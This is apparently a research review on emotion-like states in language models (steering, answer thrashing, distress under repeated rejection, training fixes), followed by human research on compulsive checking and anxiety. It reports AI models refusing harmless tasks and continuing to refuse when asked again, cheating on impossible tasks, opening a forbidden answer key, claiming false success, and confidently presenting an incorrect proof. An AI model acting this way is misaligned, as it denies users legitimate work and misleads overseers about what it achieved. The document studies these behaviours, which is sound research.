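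The numbers are also uncertain. With 50 responses per setting, the rise from 26 to 44 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 36 points. The drop to 4 percent is less likely to be chance. A larger problem is that language models judged which responses were cheating, and they often disagreed. In a second batch of responses to the same task, steering toward calm and confidence reduced cheating from 80 to 53 percent according to one Claude model, but increased it from 33 to 57 percent according to another.

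A second small study, *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), also found a reversal. It used a vector built from the difference between calm and pressuring messages about impossible programming tasks. Steering toward calm lowered the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8 to 44.8 percent in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it from 15.8 to 27.2 percent in a 0.8-billion-parameter one. The test used only four prompts. The pressuring message also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so the vector partly represents permission to cheat.

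Permission to take a shortcut seems to have mattered more than stress in Usman's prompts. The smaller model used language about shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs after the message that allowed one, but in 2 of 20 after a threat to cancel the project and in none after a message meant to shame it.

Very small models may respond to emotional steering differently from large ones, but neither study is strong enough to establish this. The Gemma result is weak evidence against the Claude finding, particularly because calm alone didn't produce the reversal, but it is a reason to test calm steering on several tasks before using it to prevent cheating.

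## Distress and self-doubt that arise without steering

Models sometimes write distressed, self-doubting text when nobody is steering them, usually because they keep failing at something. These cases help show how much of the steered behaviour users are likely to encounter. The best-documented ones come from Anthropic's training records and from experiments in which a user rejects every answer a model gives.

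### Answer thrashing

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found transcripts in which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another, a behavior Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, the model correctly reached −½S = −12, so the area S is 24. It then wrote 48, noticed the mistake, corrected it and wrote 48 again. It switched to capitals, suggested that "a demon has possessed me", derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

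The cause was a wrong answer key in the training data. It listed 48 for this problem, so the model had earned more reward for 48 than for the correct answer. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It also traced the model's "48" to an internal feature for saying 48, which was already active while the model read the problem. The model had apparently memorised the answer before it calculated anything.

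The transcript resembles the loop that the punishment vector produced in the maze experiment, but in that loop the model stopped checking anything. Opus 4.6 did recalculate, and it was right to doubt 48. Its checks failed because they didn't control what it wrote next, so checking more readily wouldn't have helped.

A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and a feature for frustration was active in some cases, but neither is a reliable sign of it. The panic feature was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, including many long traces with no distressed language. The frustration feature also became active when the model got stuck on an integral, although the model described the result as "amazing".

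Anthropic later estimated that thrashing occurs in around 0.01 percent of training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6. Some of the newer cases involved variable names in code, so any memorised sequence can apparently cause thrashing, even without a wrong answer key. The model usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and returned, for example, an empty list.

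Over 40 examples, the average activation of the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when Mythos Preview first wrote the wrong word and returned to normal when the model recovered. The timing suggests that the mistake triggers the negative state. The state might then prolong the loop, and researchers could test this by suppressing the vectors partway through.

Stronger evidence that failure can cause the distress comes from a safeguard that Anthropic abandoned. Early prototypes altered Claude Mythos 5's capabilities while it ran, to stop people from using it to develop competing models. In deployed copies of the model, they caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress similar to that seen in thrashing. Disrupting the model's reasoning was therefore enough to produce distressed behaviour, without adding an emotion vector. The launched version did not increase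 apparent distress, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

### Frustration in training and everyday use

Anthropic found that during training, Claude Opus 4.8 was prone to long stretches of anxious uncertainty, while Mythos 5 was more prone to outbursts of frustration, often with swearing. Frustration and anxiety declined in both models as training went on. Sustained uncertainty sounds much closer to over-checking than swearing does, so a single distress score could hide the difference that matters most for reliability.

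Negative emotion is uncommon in ordinary use. Before releasing the models, Anthropic analysed 40,000 conversations on its chat site and 40,000 coding sessions. It found negative emotion in 2.1 percent of the conversations and about 1.4 percent of the sessions, mostly after failed tasks or criticism from the user. Strong negative emotion was too rare to appear in the results.

Several people who used Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it called a task too difficult, said it didn't want to continue and kept refusing when they asked again. These reports are the closest the system cards come to examples of over-refusal without steering. Anthropic's monitoring for emotional language missed these refusals, so such refusals may not sound distressed. Without internal measurements from these sessions, it is unclear whether a negative state was involved.

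Failure can also make a model persist for far too long. When a tool returned no output, Mythos Preview tried to get around the problem 847 times. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, while the "desperate" vector grew more gradually. In another case, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality, and its "desperate" vector rose with the failed attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. The end of a negative state is therefore weak evidence that the model has solved the problem.

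### Gemma under repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. Many of the tasks were impossible number puzzles. In one, they asked the model to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, and falsely told it that a solution existed. Other conversations began with simple questions, such as the capital of France, or with real users' requests. Each conversation included two to seven rejections, most of them as neutral as "No, that's not right. Try again."

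Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as strong distress. In the longest conversations, more than 70 percent of the ratings for Gemma 3 27B reached that level, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma 3 27B's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one reply, it gave up, told the user "You WIN" and added 32 crying emojis.

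These scores measure language and deliberately exclude checking, since repeated attempts and long efforts did not count as negative emotion under the rating instructions. The ratings also miss some mild distress. For example, one reply containing "I feel terrible" received a zero. The researchers turned off visible reasoning where they could, so the results provide little evidence about over-checking in reasoning traces.

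When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", Gemma's average distress score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck was not enough to produce much distress. Hiding Gemma's earlier replies also reduced distress. Only about 14 percent of responses showed strong distress by the fifth turn, compared with about 80 percent in the full conversations. Distressed replies may lead to more distress, much as one "wait" can make further ones more likely. However, hiding the replies removed both the failed attempts and the emotional language, and either could have made the distress worse. Deleting only the emotional sentences would show which one did.

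The researchers also looked for changes in behaviour, but found mostly self-criticism. A few replies turned into refusals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash told a user that it would no longer respond to messages calling its answer wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues list worse task performance as an effect of the distress, but this experiment is poor evidence for that because its number puzzles have no right answer.

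### Training away the distress

Gemma's tendency to become distressed seems to come largely from its post-training. Soligo and colleagues took distressed replies from Gemma, cut them off early, reworded them, and had several models continue them. The post-trained Gemma introduced strong distress in 6 percent of its continuations of neutral openings to puzzle answers, compared with 2 percent for its base model. The post-trained Qwen and OLMo models never introduced strong distress in this test, and post-training had generally made both less distressed. Base models may therefore already be capable of this behaviour, with later training determining how readily it appears.

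A small amount of further training almost eliminated Gemma's strong distress. The researchers collected 280 pairs of replies to the puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and used DPO to make Gemma prefer the calm ones. Strong distress fell from 35 to 0.3 percent on average across all the tests, including those without puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall. Training Gemma to imitate calm replies did not work, and one version made it slightly more emotional, perhaps because its answers became much longer.

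The treatment was better at preventing distress than at ending it. When the researchers started the treated model partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38 percent of its continuations still showed strong distress. A user would rarely see this, because the treated model seldom becomes that distressed on its own.

Training against distressed language might only teach a model to hide its distress. To test this, Soligo and colleagues had the original and retrained versions of Gemma process the same frustrated conversation, and measured how strongly their middle layers favoured words for emotions. The retrained model favoured words for anger and sadness much less. Training only the last 20 or so layers did not remove the distress, which suggests that the successful training changed more than the final choice of words. But this measure could miss a state that affects behaviour without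 making emotion words more likely.

### What questionnaires show

Some researchers measure "anxiety" in a model by giving it upsetting text and then a questionnaire designed for people. Jhaveri and colleagues used one called PANAS, which asks how strongly someone feels a list of unpleasant emotions and gives a total between 10 and 50. They gave it to Gemma 3 27B after the rejection conversations in which they had read the maze axis, and after two other kinds of difficult conversation, each with its own matched version. They also had another model rate the frustration in Gemma's last reply from 0 to 10:

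| Conversation | Frustration after difficult version | Frustration after matched version |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles, seven rejections | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Everyday requests, four rejections | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Dismissive user who keeps changing the demands | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Distressed user, no rejections | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The questionnaire scores also rose, but they rose most with the dismissive user, whereas visible frustration rose most on everyday requests. After a final neutral message, the frustration in Gemma's replies almost disappeared, but its questionnaire scores stayed high. A negative state may have persisted without showing in the replies, or Gemma may have read back over the conversation and answered as a person in its position would. Asking Gemma how someone else would feel after the same conversation could help separate these explanations. If those scores were just as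 high, Gemma's scores for itself would be weak evidence about its own state.

Neither explanation is enough to predict whether the model will check more or refuse more. A high questionnaire score means that the model chose high numbers for words like "upset" or "nervous". To learn about refusal, researchers have to count refusals, as Miao and colleagues did. They also have to measure checking directly, since rejection raised Gemma's questionnaire scores but did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

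### Why steered effects may not carry over

Jhaveri and colleagues describe a gap between steered and natural states. It is clearest for a "pain" direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found in 25 models. This direction responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Steering along it raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4 percent to 25–75 percent, even when the harmful option gained the model nothing. A fear vector of the same length had no such effect. But when the surrounding text raised the pain signal without steering, the model never chose the harmful option.

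The natural signal may be much weaker than the steering, as it was in Fischl-Lanzoni's coding experiment. Researchers could test this by steering along the pain direction at the strength that ordinary text produces. If the harmful choices disappeared, the difference in strength would be enough to explain the gap. If they remained, something in the natural context would probably be preventing them when the model isn't steered.

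Another of Jhaveri's experiments shows that rejection can change behaviour without steering. Gemma received either seven rejections or seven neutral messages, then had a chance to open a forbidden answer key, claim a false success, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after the rejections and 49 percent after the neutral messages. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, so rejection had little effect on quitting, the option closest to refusal.

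A negative state may not have caused this increase. Probes for frustration and desperation did predict misbehaviour, with each standard deviation corresponding to about 31 percent higher odds. But steering Gemma toward desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about the same as steering in a random direction. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that the steering was weak. The model can also infer from seven rejections that its honest attempts aren't working, which could make it more likely to use the answer key whatever its internal state. Rejecting the answers for a neutral reason, such as a fault in the checking software, would help separate the effect of frustration from the effect of this inference.

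Jhaveri and colleagues expect natural states to become more influential as models develop more consistent goals and work on longer tasks, where they must repeatedly decide whether to persist or give up. This is plausible, but recent Claude models are some evidence against it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became increasingly distressed under repeated criticism, while later models generally did not. Training can apparently stabilise a model's reactions faster than longer tasks disturb them, at least judging by the model's language.

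### Repairs that preserve error detection

Suppressing a negative state can also stop a model from noticing failure, as Fischl-Lanzoni's strong steering of Qwen showed. A good fix should reduce needless refusals, pointless re-checking and unjustified loss of confidence, while leaving the model able to recognise when something has gone wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore argue for keeping a model's reactions within a reasonable range instead of making it as happy as possible.

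They tried several kinds of training on Gemma. Two used the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten in a calm or neutral tone, together with examples of finding and fixing a planted error. A third left out the error examples. The others trained Gemma to have a joyful personality, or to learn from synthetic documents that present failure in a more constructive way. The first two columns below show how each trained model differed from the original when continuing the same conversations after seven rejections. The last shows the change in how often it repaired an error planted in a piece of arithmetic:

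| Training | Frustration (0 to 10) | Misbehaviour (points) | Errors repaired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error review | −1.47 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions and error review | −0.68 | −16.3 | about the same |
| Calm solutions only | −0.77 | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful personality | −2.02 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The documents reduced misbehaviour most, but they also harmed error repair by far the most. They made Gemma flag 21 percent of correct solutions as needing a fix, up from 10 percent. Gemma missed more real errors while flagging more correct work, which suggests worse judgement rather than a threshold shift. Calm solutions with error review did much better. Gemma repaired more errors and flagged 12 to 16 percent of correct solutions, only slightly above the original 10 percent.

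The training that best preserved error repair may not have changed the reaction to failure much. Models trained this way also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so most of their improvement was general. Only the joyful personality and the documents clearly reduced the *extra* misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both damaged error repair. It may be hard to reduce a model's reaction to failure without also reducing its awareness of failure. But each of these two results is from a single training run, and documents with different content might do better.

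The idea behind the documents is still reasonable. They could teach a model that a failed attempt is normal and often informative, without teaching it that the attempt succeeded. Researchers could test this more strictly by training one copy of a model on such documents, leaving another untreated, and adding the maze experiment's punishment vector to both. They would first check that the vector shifts both copies' internal activity by the same amount, because the training might change how the model responds to it. They would then compare the copies' doubt, confidence and refusals of harmless requests, and give both some correct solutions and some with planted errors. If the documents work, the treated copy should refuse fewer harmless requests and re-check fewer correct solutions, but find just as many of the errors.

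## Repeated checking in people and the loss of confidence

People also re-check finished work, and some find it very hard to stop. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), intrusive thoughts or repeated acts cause serious distress or disrupt daily life. Many patients repeatedly check a lock, a light switch or a gas stove. *What Checkers Actually Check* (Harkin, Miellet and Kessler, 2012) puts the share of patients who check at 50 to 80 percent, and estimates that about 15 percent of the general population have milder checking tendencies.

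Patients usually say they check to feel more certain. In experiments, mostly with healthy volunteers, psychologists have found that checking can instead make people trust their memory less, an effect called memory distrust.

### The virtual stove

The original experiment, van den Hout and Kindt's *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003), had healthy volunteers operate a gas stove on a computer screen. On each trial, they turned on three of the six rings, turned them off and checked them. After the first trial, they said which three rings they had been told to check, then rated their confidence in that answer and how vivid and detailed their memory was.

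Half of the participants then repeated the routine 20 times, with various combinations of rings. The other half did the 20 trials with virtual light bulbs instead. Finally, everyone did one more stove trial and answered the same questions about it.

Both groups still remembered the rings well, but confidence, vividness and detail dropped sharply in the group that had kept checking the stove and not in the group that had checked light bulbs. Boredom or tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups had clicked a similar amount.

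The first experiment had 39 participants, and a second with 40 gave the same result. The first memory test might have warned participants that another was coming and kept the light-bulb group unusually alert. Van den Hout and Kindt therefore ran a third experiment with 40 participants, without the first memory test, and again found lower confidence in the stove group.

Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, later combined 28 experiments of this kind, with more than 1,600 participants. The table shows how much further each measure fell after repeated checking of the same thing than after checking something else. Hedges's g, like Cohen's d, measures the difference in standard deviations:

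| Measure | Experiments | Hedges's g | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 28 | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.05 |
| Vividness | 27 | 0.90 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Detail | 27 | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.03 |
| Accuracy | 17 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.47 |

The last row corrects the original finding. Repeated checking does make memory slightly less accurate, but only three of the 17 experiments could detect this on their own. Some of the loss of confidence is therefore justified.

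### Why confidence falls

In Van den Hout and Kindt's explanation of the effect, repetition makes the stove familiar, so people don't pay much attention to how it looks while checking. Their memory of the last check is therefore faint, and they take the faintness as a reason to distrust the memory.

Van den Hout and colleagues found some support for this when 88 students did a new version of the task. The students got faster over about the first ten trials and then levelled off, as they would if the checks were becoming automatic. But people speed up at almost any task they practise, so this is fairly weak evidence for the rest of the explanation.

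A simpler possibility is that people mix up the last check with the earlier ones. The three rings checked last are harder to remember after more than 20 stove trials than after the light-bulb group's two. On this account, participants lose confidence partly because the question has become harder.

If so, repeating any action should have a similar effect. In *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence*, Medway and Jones (2013) had 113 participants repeatedly check or use a virtual stove or light bulb, and found that repeated use also led to memory distrust. Burns, Dalterio and colleagues (2020) replicated the usual drop in memory confidence in the stove task but, as their title indicates, *Not all checking decreases memory confidence*.

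The stove task also differs from everyday doubt in two ways. Participants had to remember *which* rings they had dealt with, whereas someone who goes back to check the stove wants to know whether the gas is off. Participants also turned rings on and off again in each trial, whereas a worried person usually returns to a stove that nobody has touched. The task shows that repetition can weaken confidence in a memory, but not that repeatedly looking at the same knob makes people less sure that it is off.

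Many of the 88 students also had a reason for doubt, because they had made mistakes that earlier versions of the task couldn't detect. When asked which items they had been told to use, between 78 and 94 percent answered correctly, depending on the group and the test. But according to the program's record of their actions, only 41 to 46 percent had followed the instruction exactly. Van den Hout and colleagues suggest that students were careless because mistakes had no consequences. The errors didn't clearly increase with repetition, so they can't explain why confidence fell.

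### Real stoves and mental checks

The effect also appears with real objects. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, asked 50 students to operate and check either a kitchen stove or a kitchen tap 19 times, then do a final check of the stove. Only the students who had repeatedly checked the stove reported less confident, vivid and detailed memories.

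Radomsky and Alcolado (2010), in *Don't even think about checking*, then tested checking that takes place only in the mind. They taught 62 students to check a real stove by hand, and to sit facing away from it with their eyes closed and vividly imagine doing the same. Each student did ten trials of one kind. Before and after these trials, the students did one check of each kind and answered questions about it. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100, and accuracy is the percentage correct:

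| Repeated checks | Memory tested | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Physical check | 89.5 | 54.9 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Physical | Mental check | 79.9 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 98.9 |
| Mental | Mental check | 81.5 | 41.1 | 95.6 | 82.6 |
| Mental | Physical check | 84.6 | 90.8 | 96.0 | 98.9 |

Confidence fell by 35 to 40 points, while accuracy fell by only 8 to 13. A confidence rating isn't a probability, but the students seem to have become far less sure than their performance warranted.

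Each kind of checking reduced confidence only in memories of the same kind. This fits the idea of an automatic routine, but it also fits the simpler explanation, because a single physical check is easy to remember after ten imagined ones. Radomsky and Alcolado also could not confirm that the students imagined the checks as instructed.

The loss of confidence may not last. Toffolo, van den Hout and colleagues (2016), in *Check, check, double check*, tested whether the distrust builds up over two sessions of checking. With a real stove, the ratings recovered between sessions. A few minutes of repeated checking is therefore unlikely to make a healthy person distrust their memory for long.

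Mental checking is the closest human parallel to a reasoning trace, since both involve going over something again without acting on the world. But a model's earlier reasoning normally stays in its context word for word, so it doesn't fade as a person's memory of a check does. In the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected, the models also tended to grow more confident as they reasoned. Over-checking in models therefore probably doesn't depend on this kind of memory distrust.

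Researchers could test this by copying the stove design. In one group of runs, the model would re-check a correct answer ten times, while in another it would use the same number of tokens to check unrelated answers. If its confidence in the original answer fell only in the first group, repetition itself would be causing the doubt.

### Checking the body

Repeatedly checking one's own weight or shape is a common symptom of eating disorders. Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach (2024), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty*, studied its effect in 77 women who reported no eating disorder. The women stood in front of a mirror and examined six body parts in a random order. They then named the last part they had checked and rated how certain they were.

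For the next seven and a half minutes, 39 of the women examined and measured the same body parts, eight times each. The other 38 did the same with six parts of a toy truck. All of them then repeated the mirror check and the questions.

Certainty fell in the body-checking group but not significantly in the truck group. The difference between these changes had a partial eta squared of 0.11, so it accounted for 11 percent of the variation in certainty that the other effects in the analysis left unexplained. Ben Zaken Linn and colleagues consider this a medium to large effect. They had not registered their analysis in advance, so the result needs replication.

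The women's memory did not get measurably worse, but the test was too easy to reveal a small decline, since about 95 percent of answers were correct. The women also had to recall only which body part they had checked last. A woman with an eating disorder is more likely to worry about whether her waist has changed than about the order in which she checked. The experiment doesn't show that body checking makes people less certain about their size, though researchers could easily ask them about this.

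### From doubt back to checking

In 2002, the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that compulsive checking sustains itself. A person checks to become certain, the checking lowers confidence in memory, and the lower confidence leads to more checking. The stove experiments tested only whether checking lowers confidence in memory. Participants checked because an experimenter told them to, and nobody measured whether their new doubts made them want to keep checking.

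Alcolado and Radomsky (2011), in *Believe in yourself*, tested the last step by giving students false feedback on a memory test. They told some students their scores were very low (35th to 40th percentile) and others that theirs were very high (85th to 90th). The students then played a card-matching game in a laboratory kitchen and turned off the light as they left. Back in the testing room, they rated their urge to check an answer about the game and to check that the light was off.

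The students who believed their memory was poor reported stronger urges to check, even though the two groups remembered the game and the light equally well. The effect was moderate for the game (partial eta squared 0.06) and slightly smaller for the light (0.05), where it narrowly missed the stricter significance threshold that Alcolado and Radomsky set because they ran two tests. The groups differed more in their urge to discard the results and try again.

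These results warrant caution for several reasons. Alcolado and Radomsky excluded 21 of the 119 students because the feedback hadn't changed their view of their memory as intended. The remaining groups were therefore no longer fully random and may have contained people unusually open to suggestion. Students given negative feedback were also told that they might not be able to rely on their memory to judge how well they had done, which comes close to advising them to check. No group received neutral feedback, so praise may have lowered the urge to check as much as criticism raised it.

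*Diminished confidence in prospective memory causes doubts and urges to check* (Cuttler, Sirois-Delisle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar effect with prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Participants who were falsely told they had done badly reported more doubt and stronger urges to check than those who were falsely told they had done well. Like the earlier study, this one measured urges, which people don't always act on. The evidence for this half of the loop is stronger in models, because lowering their confidence by steering made them actually backtrack more.

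The two halves together make Rachman's loop plausible, but no experiment described here follows one person through the whole loop. Ordinary people check things daily without getting stuck, so something must usually stop the process. A person may feel sure enough or need to do something else.

### Checking more when a decision is hard

In everyday life, people choose when to check. Baptista, Maheu and colleagues (2021) gave 28 healthy participants that choice in *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior*. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, and could replay the movement as often as they liked before answering. The researchers adjusted the difficulty to each person's eyesight and varied it from trial to trial.

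The participants replayed difficult movements more often. But their answers were less accurate after a replay than when they answered immediately, at the same level of difficulty. The gap was largest on the easiest trials.

Baptista and colleagues conclude that checking harmed performance. They suggest that repeated viewing may interfere with the decision, or that participants may have been confused because the dots appeared in new positions on each replay. They had not expected this result and call for further studies to replicate it.

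Another explanation is that participants asked for a replay when they had seen the movement badly. Someone who needs to see an easy movement twice may have blinked or lost concentration. Their answer could then be less accurate than usual even if the replay helped. Experimenters could test this by forcing replays on randomly chosen trials and comparing the accuracy. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether long reasoning traces cause errors, and it has a similar solution.

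In the study, people whose confidence ratings better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones also matched their checking more closely to the difficulty. So did people who reported more obsessive-compulsive symptoms. People who reported more distrust of their own memory and thinking matched it less closely.

The result for symptoms is surprising, since one might expect people with more symptoms to check indiscriminately. It is also fragile, because the symptom and distrust scores had opposite effects in the same analysis of 28 people even though they tended to rise together (correlation 0.42). The evidence for each effect was only moderately strong (p = 0.019 and 0.039). None of the participants was a patient, so the result doesn't suggest that compulsive checking is well targeted.

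If the result for distrust holds up, it would matter more for reliability. Checking is more useful when the first answer is likely to be wrong, so checking because of general self-doubt will waste effort on easy questions. Steering a model toward doubt on every question has a similar weakness.

### What is different about compulsive checking

Most of these experiments tested people without a disorder, to see whether repetition alone could produce doubt. This makes the cause clearer, but it can't show how much of a patient's doubt comes from repetition, because a patient may already distrust their memory before the first check.

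Research on patients generally finds more of a problem with confidence than with memory. *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that patients who check tend to remember as well as other people but trust their memory less. Patients with OCD as a whole have some memory problems, especially with holding and updating visual information. Harkin and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found measurable memory impairments in checkers, which suggests that their problems aren't limited to confidence.

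Low confidence isn't universal among patients either. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* (Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 studies of people with OCD. In 16, patients were less confident than a comparison group in at least some conditions, while the other seven found no difference. In two of the 16, the lower confidence appeared when patients had a high level of responsibility. This fits Rachman's view that people check most when they feel responsible for preventing serious harm. The standard experiment largely leaves out this cause, because a virtual stove can't start a real fire.

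Some people check more without being less confident. Hoven and colleagues describe a study in which Ben Shachar and others tested the general knowledge of 47 volunteers, none of them patients. Those with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies were as confident as the rest, and their confidence was as accurate, but they were more reluctant to give their answers, apparently because they needed to be surer before committing themselves. This higher threshold is more like a model declining to answer than a model losing confidence in what it knows.

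Harkin and colleagues directly observed a small amount of extra checking. They showed 35 students four letters in a grid, then asked where a particular letter had been. In many trials, that letter had not been in the grid. On these trials, the 18 students with strong checking tendencies took 2.0 seconds to respond, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other 17. The students with strong checking tendencies also looked more at the places where letters had been and at those that had been empty.

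The extra time made no difference to their decisions, as both groups dismissed about 97 percent of the trick questions. The students' extra check was redundant, but it took less than half a second, whereas a compulsive ritual can stop someone leaving the house. Most redundant checks in a reasoning trace are more like the students' check. A model that keeps re-checking until it runs out of tokens without answering would be closer to compulsive checking.

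### Changing answers in exams

Exams offer a good test of ordinary second-guessing, because the paper often shows both the first answer and the final one. Many students believe that they should stick with their first answer. In 2005, the psychologists Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller tested this belief by examining eraser marks on 1,561 students' multiple-choice psychology exams. They found 3,291 changed answers:

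| Change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 51% |
| Right to wrong | 25% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 23% |

Helpful changes were twice as common as harmful ones. On average, students gained about half a question, so the effect on an individual's grade was usually small. Earlier studies had mostly found the same pattern.

The students chose which answers to change, presumably because they had noticed a misread question or remembered a relevant fact. If an anxious student started changing answers on weaker grounds, the additional changes could easily do more harm than good, so the result doesn't mean that students should change more answers.

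Similarly, in the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, helpful changes were about twice as common as harmful ones without steering, but the extra changes that came with lowered confidence did as much harm as good.

Kruger and his colleagues argue that people distrust answer-changing because harmful changes are easier to remember. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one had the mark and lost it, which leads to thoughts of "if only". Keeping a wrong answer loses the same mark but causes less regret. Over the years, students build up vivid memories of changes that hurt them and forget many that helped.

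People who read reasoning traces could make the same mistake. After seeing several traces in which a model finds the right answer, writes "Wait" and switches to a wrong one, they may conclude that backtracking is harmful, because these traces are more memorable than those in which a model stops too early and gives a wrong answer.

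## How anxiety changes accuracy, speed and caution in people

Repeated checking makes people less sure of what they remember. Anxiety has less consistent effects. Anxious people often do a task as well as calm people but take longer. In some experiments they make more mistakes, and in a few they make fewer.

### Worry and extra effort

*Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007) explains the slowness with attentional control theory. Worrying about failure takes up part of working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. But an anxious person also has a reason to try harder, because doing well would relieve the anxiety. The theory therefore predicts that anxiety harms effectiveness, which usually means accuracy, less than efficiency, which is how much time and effort that accuracy takes.

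The theory also predicts that anxiety will make it harder to ignore distractions, hold back automatic responses and switch between tasks, but will have less effect on keeping track of changing information. On this account, a person who feels threatened has good reason to look around for danger, so their attention follows their current goal less closely and is more easily caught by whatever stands out.

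*Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness* reports eye-movement experiments in which participants had to look away from a cue, against the natural urge to look at it. Anxious people took longer to make a correct movement, especially when the cue was threatening, but made no more errors than other people. When they only had to look toward the cue, they were as fast as the others.

Attentional control theory is hard to refute. Slower responses with normal accuracy support it. Lower accuracy also fits if people had no effort to spare. Even normal speed and accuracy could fit if anxious people were trying harder in a way nobody measured.

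Slowness with normal accuracy can also hide two changes that cancel out. Imagine someone drawing cards from a very large deck, trying to work out whether it contains more red cards or more black ones. They stop when one colour is ahead by a certain number of cards, which is their threshold. Distraction makes each card less informative, as if the majority colour made up 55 percent of the deck instead of 60:

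| Person | Majority colour | Lead required | Correct guesses | Average cards drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 60% | 2 | 69% | 4 |
| Careful | 60% | 4 | 84% | 13 |
| Distracted | 55% | 4 | 69% | 15 |
| Distracted but extra careful | 55% | 8 | 83% | 53 |

The careful person is slower and more accurate than the hasty one only because of a higher threshold. Distraction worsens judgement, so it lowers accuracy at the same threshold. The extra careful person makes up for distraction by raising the threshold, but needs four times as many cards as the careful person to reach almost the same accuracy.

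The anxious people in the eye-movement experiments most resemble the extra careful person. If they had only raised their threshold, they should have made fewer errors than everyone else, unless errors were already too rare for a difference to show.

### Working memory in anxious people

The meta-analysis *Anxiety and Working Memory* covers 177 samples with 22,061 people. With 20 outlying results excluded, more anxious people scored lower on working memory tests by a Hedges's g of 0.31 (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.36). At that difference, about 62 percent of less anxious people would score above the average anxious person. The gap was 0.37 for people with a diagnosed disorder and 0.25 for people without one.

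Worry had a stronger association with poor scores (0.45) than bodily arousal did (0.33), as attentional control theory would suggest. But only 11 samples measured worry, and the difference could easily be chance. Anxiety's association with poor scores was only slightly weaker on simple tests, where people repeat a list (0.30), than on complex ones, where they do another task while remembering it (0.35). If anxiety mainly disrupted the control of attention, the association should have been considerably stronger on complex tests. The gap was wider among patients, at 0.32 for simple tests and 0.57 for complex ones, although the larger figure comes from eight samples.

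Math anxiety shows a similar association. *Working Memory and Its Mediating Role on the Relationship of Math Anxiety* reports a correlation of −0.17 between math anxiety and working memory across 16,589 people, roughly equivalent to a g of 0.34. Results for children with anxiety disorders are less clear. *Working memory and inhibitory control deficits in children with ADHD* cites one meta-analysis that found a small impairment, one that found none, and one in which anxious children were slightly more accurate.

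Remembering fewer items looks more like worse judgement than a threshold shift, because being more cautious doesn't bring back a forgotten digit. But these studies compare different people, so they can't show that anxiety caused the poor scores. People who struggle to keep things in mind may instead become anxious because they often fail at tasks that require it.

Anxious people don't seem to be worse at noticing their mistakes. The meta-analysis *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* found that their brains respond more strongly to errors, but that they perform no worse on the same tasks. The proposed explanation is that the stronger response is part of the effort that compensates for worry.

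### Holding back under threat of shock

To test whether anxiety causes these effects, researchers can make people anxious for a few minutes. They attach electrodes and tell participants that a shock may come at any time during some blocks of a task but never during others. Each participant does both kinds of block, so differences in ability between people can't explain the results.

Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, used this method with 22 healthy adults. Participants had to press a key for an equals sign and do nothing for the letter O. Only about one symbol in ten was an O, so pressing became a habit. Participants held back on 79 percent of the Os under threat, compared with 70 percent when they were safe. In both conditions, they responded to 90 percent of the equals signs and took about 360 milliseconds.

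The participants apparently got slightly better at stopping themselves on the right occasions. If they had only become more reluctant to press, they should also have missed more equals signs. Calculated from the group averages, d′, the signal detection measure of sensitivity, rose from 1.8 to 2.1. If it had stayed at 1.8, holding back on 79 percent of the Os would have meant missing about 16 percent of the equals signs instead of 10.

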